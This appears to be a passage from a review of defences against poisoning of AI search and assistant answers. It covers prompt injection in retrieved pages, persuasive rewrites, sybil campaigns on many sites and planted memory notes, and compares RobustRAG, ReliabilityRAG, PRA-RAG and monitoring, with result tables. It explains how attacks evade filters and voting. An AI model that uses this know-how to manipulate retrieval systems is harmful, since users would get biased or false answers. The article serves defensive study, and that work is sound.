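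A second defence deals with rewritten pages that still get through. A language model compares cases where the system resisted an attack with cases where it failed, and writes general advice on which sources to rely on. The software includes this advice in every request to the model that writes the answer.

Together, the reranker and the advice reduced the average attack success rate from 50.3% to 6.2% across five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On GPT-5.5, the reranker alone cut the rate from 45.5% to 10.1%, and the advice alone cut it to 10.4%. Four of the seven rewriting methods were not used in the training, so this is better evidence about new attacks than the guard experiment provides. Answer quality, as judged by a model, hardly changed. A filter for unpredictable text left the success rate at 50.0%.

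However, Li and colleagues checked that the system still used ordinary pages, but not that it treated honest rewrites fairly. Each query had ten pages, and five went on to the answering model, so a page chosen at random would have a 50% chance of reaching it. A success rate of 6.2% suggests that the defence nearly shuts out rewritten pages instead of just cancelling the advantage of rewriting. The rewriting methods included ordinary GEO, which a seller can use to add true and useful details. She might end up worse off than if she had left her vague description alone.

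### Answering from each passage separately

All the defences so far depend on recognising or resisting bad text. An operator can also accept that some will get through and limit the damage. Xiang and colleagues have the language model answer the question several times, each time from only one passage or a small group, and then combine the answers. A malicious passage can still control the answer the model writes from it, but it can't affect the others.

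The simplest way to combine the answers is a vote. Suppose someone asks whether a budget airline charges for cabin suitcases, and the search finds ten passages. Seven lead to the answer "yes" and three to "no". If an attacker alters one of the seven, the vote is 6–4 and "yes" still wins. If the attacker alters two, it is 5–5, and the correct answer is no longer certain to win. As with a flipped vote on a leaderboard, each altered passage narrows the lead by two, so the answer is safe if:

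lead > 2 × number of altered passages

Here the lead is four, which is more than two but not more than four. This guarantee holds whatever the attacker writes, even if they know exactly how the defence works. The guards and retrained models have no such guarantee.

Free-text answers are harder to count than "yes" and "no", because differently worded answers, such as "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest", can mean the same thing. Xiang and colleagues' system, RobustRAG, therefore extracts keywords from each separate answer, keeps the ones that appear in enough answers, and has the model write a final answer from those keywords. Each malicious passage can add only one to a keyword's count.

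On a set of questions about the news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly with no attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. For 38% of the questions, the researchers could prove that RobustRAG's answer would stay correct whatever the attacker wrote. They could not prove this for any of the ordinary system's answers. They mainly considered an attacker who controls one passage in ten. In tests with actual attacks, RobustRAG cut the attacks' success rate from over 90% to about 10%.

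The method takes more computation because the model must answer each question several times, and it loses information spread over several pages. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, measured this loss on short news questions and on biographies. They also tested their own method, which gives more weight to pages that rank high in the search. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini with ten pages, one containing a prompt injection. News answers are scored by the percentage correct and biographies by a model's rating out of 100.

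| System | News: no attack | News: first page attacked | News: tenth page attacked | Biographies: no attack | Biographies: first page attacked | Biographies: tenth page attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77 | 49 | 64 | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG | 71 | 68 | 70 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

RobustRAG protected the biographies well, but even without an attack they scored about 20 points lower than the ordinary system's. An operator would have to accept this drop in quality on every answer to guard against attacks that might be rare.

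### Giving trusted sources more weight

ReliabilityRAG avoids most of this loss by using separate answers only to choose which pages to trust. The language model first answers from each page alone, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system keeps the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict each other. If pages 1, 2 and 3 tie with pages 1, 2 and 5, it prefers the first set, because page 3 ranks above page 5. The language model then reads the chosen pages together and writes the final answer.

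For longer lists, Shen and colleagues draw many small random samples of pages and compare the resulting answers. Each page is 10% less likely to be picked than the one above it. With 50 pages, the first has about a 10% chance in each draw and the last about 0.06%. A small Mistral model answered 72% of the news questions correctly when the attacker controlled the last page, the same as with no attack. Accuracy fell to 54% when the attacker controlled the first page.

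Researchers disagree about whether search rank deserves this trust. Shen and colleagues argue that getting a bad page to the top is difficult because search engines have had more than 20 years to learn to resist spam. Xiang and colleagues treat rank as something an attacker can manipulate, and RobustRAG ignores it. Some attacks support the second view. For example, CORE's reasoning text makes a listing easier to retrieve, so a defence that trusts rank could also give that listing more weight. An operator would do better to use signals that the page's text can't change, such as how long a site has existed or whether a seller has verified sales.

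*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looks for agreement between passages without asking the model for an answer from each one. The system represents the passages as numbers, as dense retrieval does, and forms every possible small group of passages. It then finds the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the groups, and bases the answer on the group at its centre. With 20% of the passages poisoned, the system answered 71% of questions correctly, and the attack succeeded in 1% of cases.

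This method also depends on a clean majority, but of groups instead of passages. Ten passages form 45 pairs. If two passages are poisoned, 28 pairs are clean, which is more than half. If three are poisoned, only 21 are clean and the guarantee no longer holds.

### One publisher on many sites

Every method that counts agreement relies on most of the pages being honest and their authors not having coordinated. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) gives the example of three analysts who predict that a company will default. If one studied its accounts, another studied its bank payments and the third interviewed its suppliers, their agreement is strong evidence. If all three used the same source, their reports are worth no more than one. An AI system can create the appearance of independent agreement by itself if it sends one article to several agents and counts their summaries as separate opinions.

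An attacker can create a majority on purpose by publishing many posts. The GEO vendor that Liu and colleagues hired published 13 on five sites. If six such posts reach the top ten, they outnumber the honest pages and win the vote. The defence would then make matters worse by discarding the honest pages as the minority.

Attackers can evade duplicate removal by rewording their text. In *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, Lee and Kim (2026) had a language model write groups of six passages that supported the same false answer in different words. A filter that flagged passages with at least 60% of their words in common caught every group of identical copies but none of the reworded groups.

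A filter that compares meanings caught more, but it also flagged honest passages about the same subject:

| Similarity needed for a flag | Varied groups caught (%) | Honest pairs on the same topic flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 98.6 | 12.1 |
| 0.95 | 85.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.99 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

The varied passages were also more effective. When six of ten passages supported the false answer, one large model gave that answer 22.8% of the time if the wording varied and 4.0% if the passages were identical. In both cases, it gave the correct answer less than 20% of the time. The rest of the time, it declined to answer or gave a different wrong answer. The attack success rate doesn't count those responses, but they may be enough for a competitor who only wants to prevent the correct answer from appearing.

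Methods that estimate each source's reliability have a similar problem if they judge a source by how often others agree with it. *Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method* (2026) analyses four established methods of this kind and finds that a large enough group of fake sources can defeat them all. One of them has a small margin of safety against a single fake source but none against a group.

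Better scoring can help in some cases. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) reports a test in which several sources always agreed with each other because they made only generic statements. A majority vote rated these sources the most reliable, but peer prediction, a method that rewards sources for informative claims instead of agreement, rated them very low. A seller's planted reviews would be harder to detect because they make a specific claim about a specific product.

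An operator could instead count all the pages from one owner as a single vote. The operator would need to know who owns each page, and the method would still miss Bailyn's hot tub campaign, because the websites carrying the praise have different owners. The influence limiter for recommenders doesn't depend on identity, but it needs feedback, and a search engine rarely gets feedback on whether its answer about hot tubs was right.

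### Advice has no correct answer to vote on

Voting suits questions such as whether an airline charges for cabin bags. It suits product advice less well, because ten honest reviewers may recommend seven different suitcases. If three choose one model, two choose another, and the other five each choose a different one, the leader is ahead by only one vote. The guarantee then fails if an attacker alters a single page, because switching one of the leader's three votes to the runner-up makes the runner-up win 3–2.

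Looking for contradictions can also miss a planted recommendation. Shen and colleagues assume that it will conflict with the honest pages. That works for "What is the best-selling car?", but a page that recommends one suitcase doesn't contradict a page that recommends another, so the planted page could stay in the trusted set.

An operator can still use these methods for the factual parts of the advice. It could check a suitcase's weight and price against several sources and then apply the shopper's own criteria, instead of counting how many pages call it the best. Sellers would then gain less from planting praise but more from planting false specifications. Obscure products may have no second source to check.

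### What users and companies can do

An assistant can show its sources next to each claim, so a user can see that "highest-rated for sciatica" comes from a hot tub dealer's website. Many people never open links, so naming the kind of source in the answer itself, for example "according to the manufacturer", would help more.

Microsoft advises users to check their assistant's saved memories in the settings, delete any they don't recognise, and consider clearing the memory after clicking a suspicious link. It also warns that a saved memory describing a website as trustworthy may lead the assistant to trust comments that strangers have posted there.

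Few users are likely to check their settings regularly. An assistant could reduce the need for this by asking before it saves a note and recording the note's source. Microsoft suggests that users ask the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references, which may expose a planted note. But a model can write a plausible explanation that leaves the note out.

Companies can search their employees' email and chat messages for links that open an AI assistant with words such as "remember" or "trusted source" in the address. Microsoft has published ready-made searches for customers of its security software. These searches can show who received such a link and, in some cases, who clicked it. They depend on a list of known words, so they could miss links that use new wording.

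Operators can monitor for sudden changes by asking their own system the same questions every day. Suppose a brand normally appears in 10 of 200 answers. Chance alone would usually keep the daily figure between about 4 and 16, so a jump to 25 is worth investigating. The cause might be a planted campaign, a successful product launch or a change to the model. An operator that tracks 10,000 brands will also see many unusual days by chance, so it needs a high threshold or a second check. Monitoring also misses campaigns that build up slowly, and it doesn't protect people who asked before the change was detected. Outside auditors can ask the same questions, which matters if the operator is biasing the answers.

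### Which defence suits which attack

The table combines measured results with inferences from how each defence works. "Untested" means none of the studies discussed here measured that combination. "Strong" applies only to attackers who did not adapt to the defence, except for voting, which can also withstand attackers who know the defence.

| Defence | Commands hidden in a page | Persuasive text or fake reviews | False facts on one page | One claim on many sites | Planted memory note |
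|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard tuned on known attacks | Strong | Strong | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Screening for persuasion | Untested | Strong for products, weaker for web pages | Weak against made-up statistics | Untested | Untested |
| Separating instructions from data | Helps until attackers adapt | No | No | No | Little, because the request seems to come from the user |
| Scoring each document alone | Untested | Protects rivals' scores, but not the seller's own | No | No | No |
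| Reranker trained against rewrites, plus advice | Untested | Strong on rewritten pages, but may penalise honest ones | Untested | Untested | No |
| Separate answers and a vote | Strong if honest pages have a large lead | Weak for product advice | Strong if honest pages have a large lead | No | No |
| More weight for high-ranking pages | Strong, less so if the page ranks first | Weak if the text also raises the page's rank | Helps if the page ranks low | Helps only if the pages rank low | No |
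| Inspecting memory | No | No | No | No | Yes, if the user looks |
| Monitoring for sudden changes | May reveal it afterwards | May reveal it afterwards | May reveal it afterwards | May reveal it afterwards | No, because it affects only one user |
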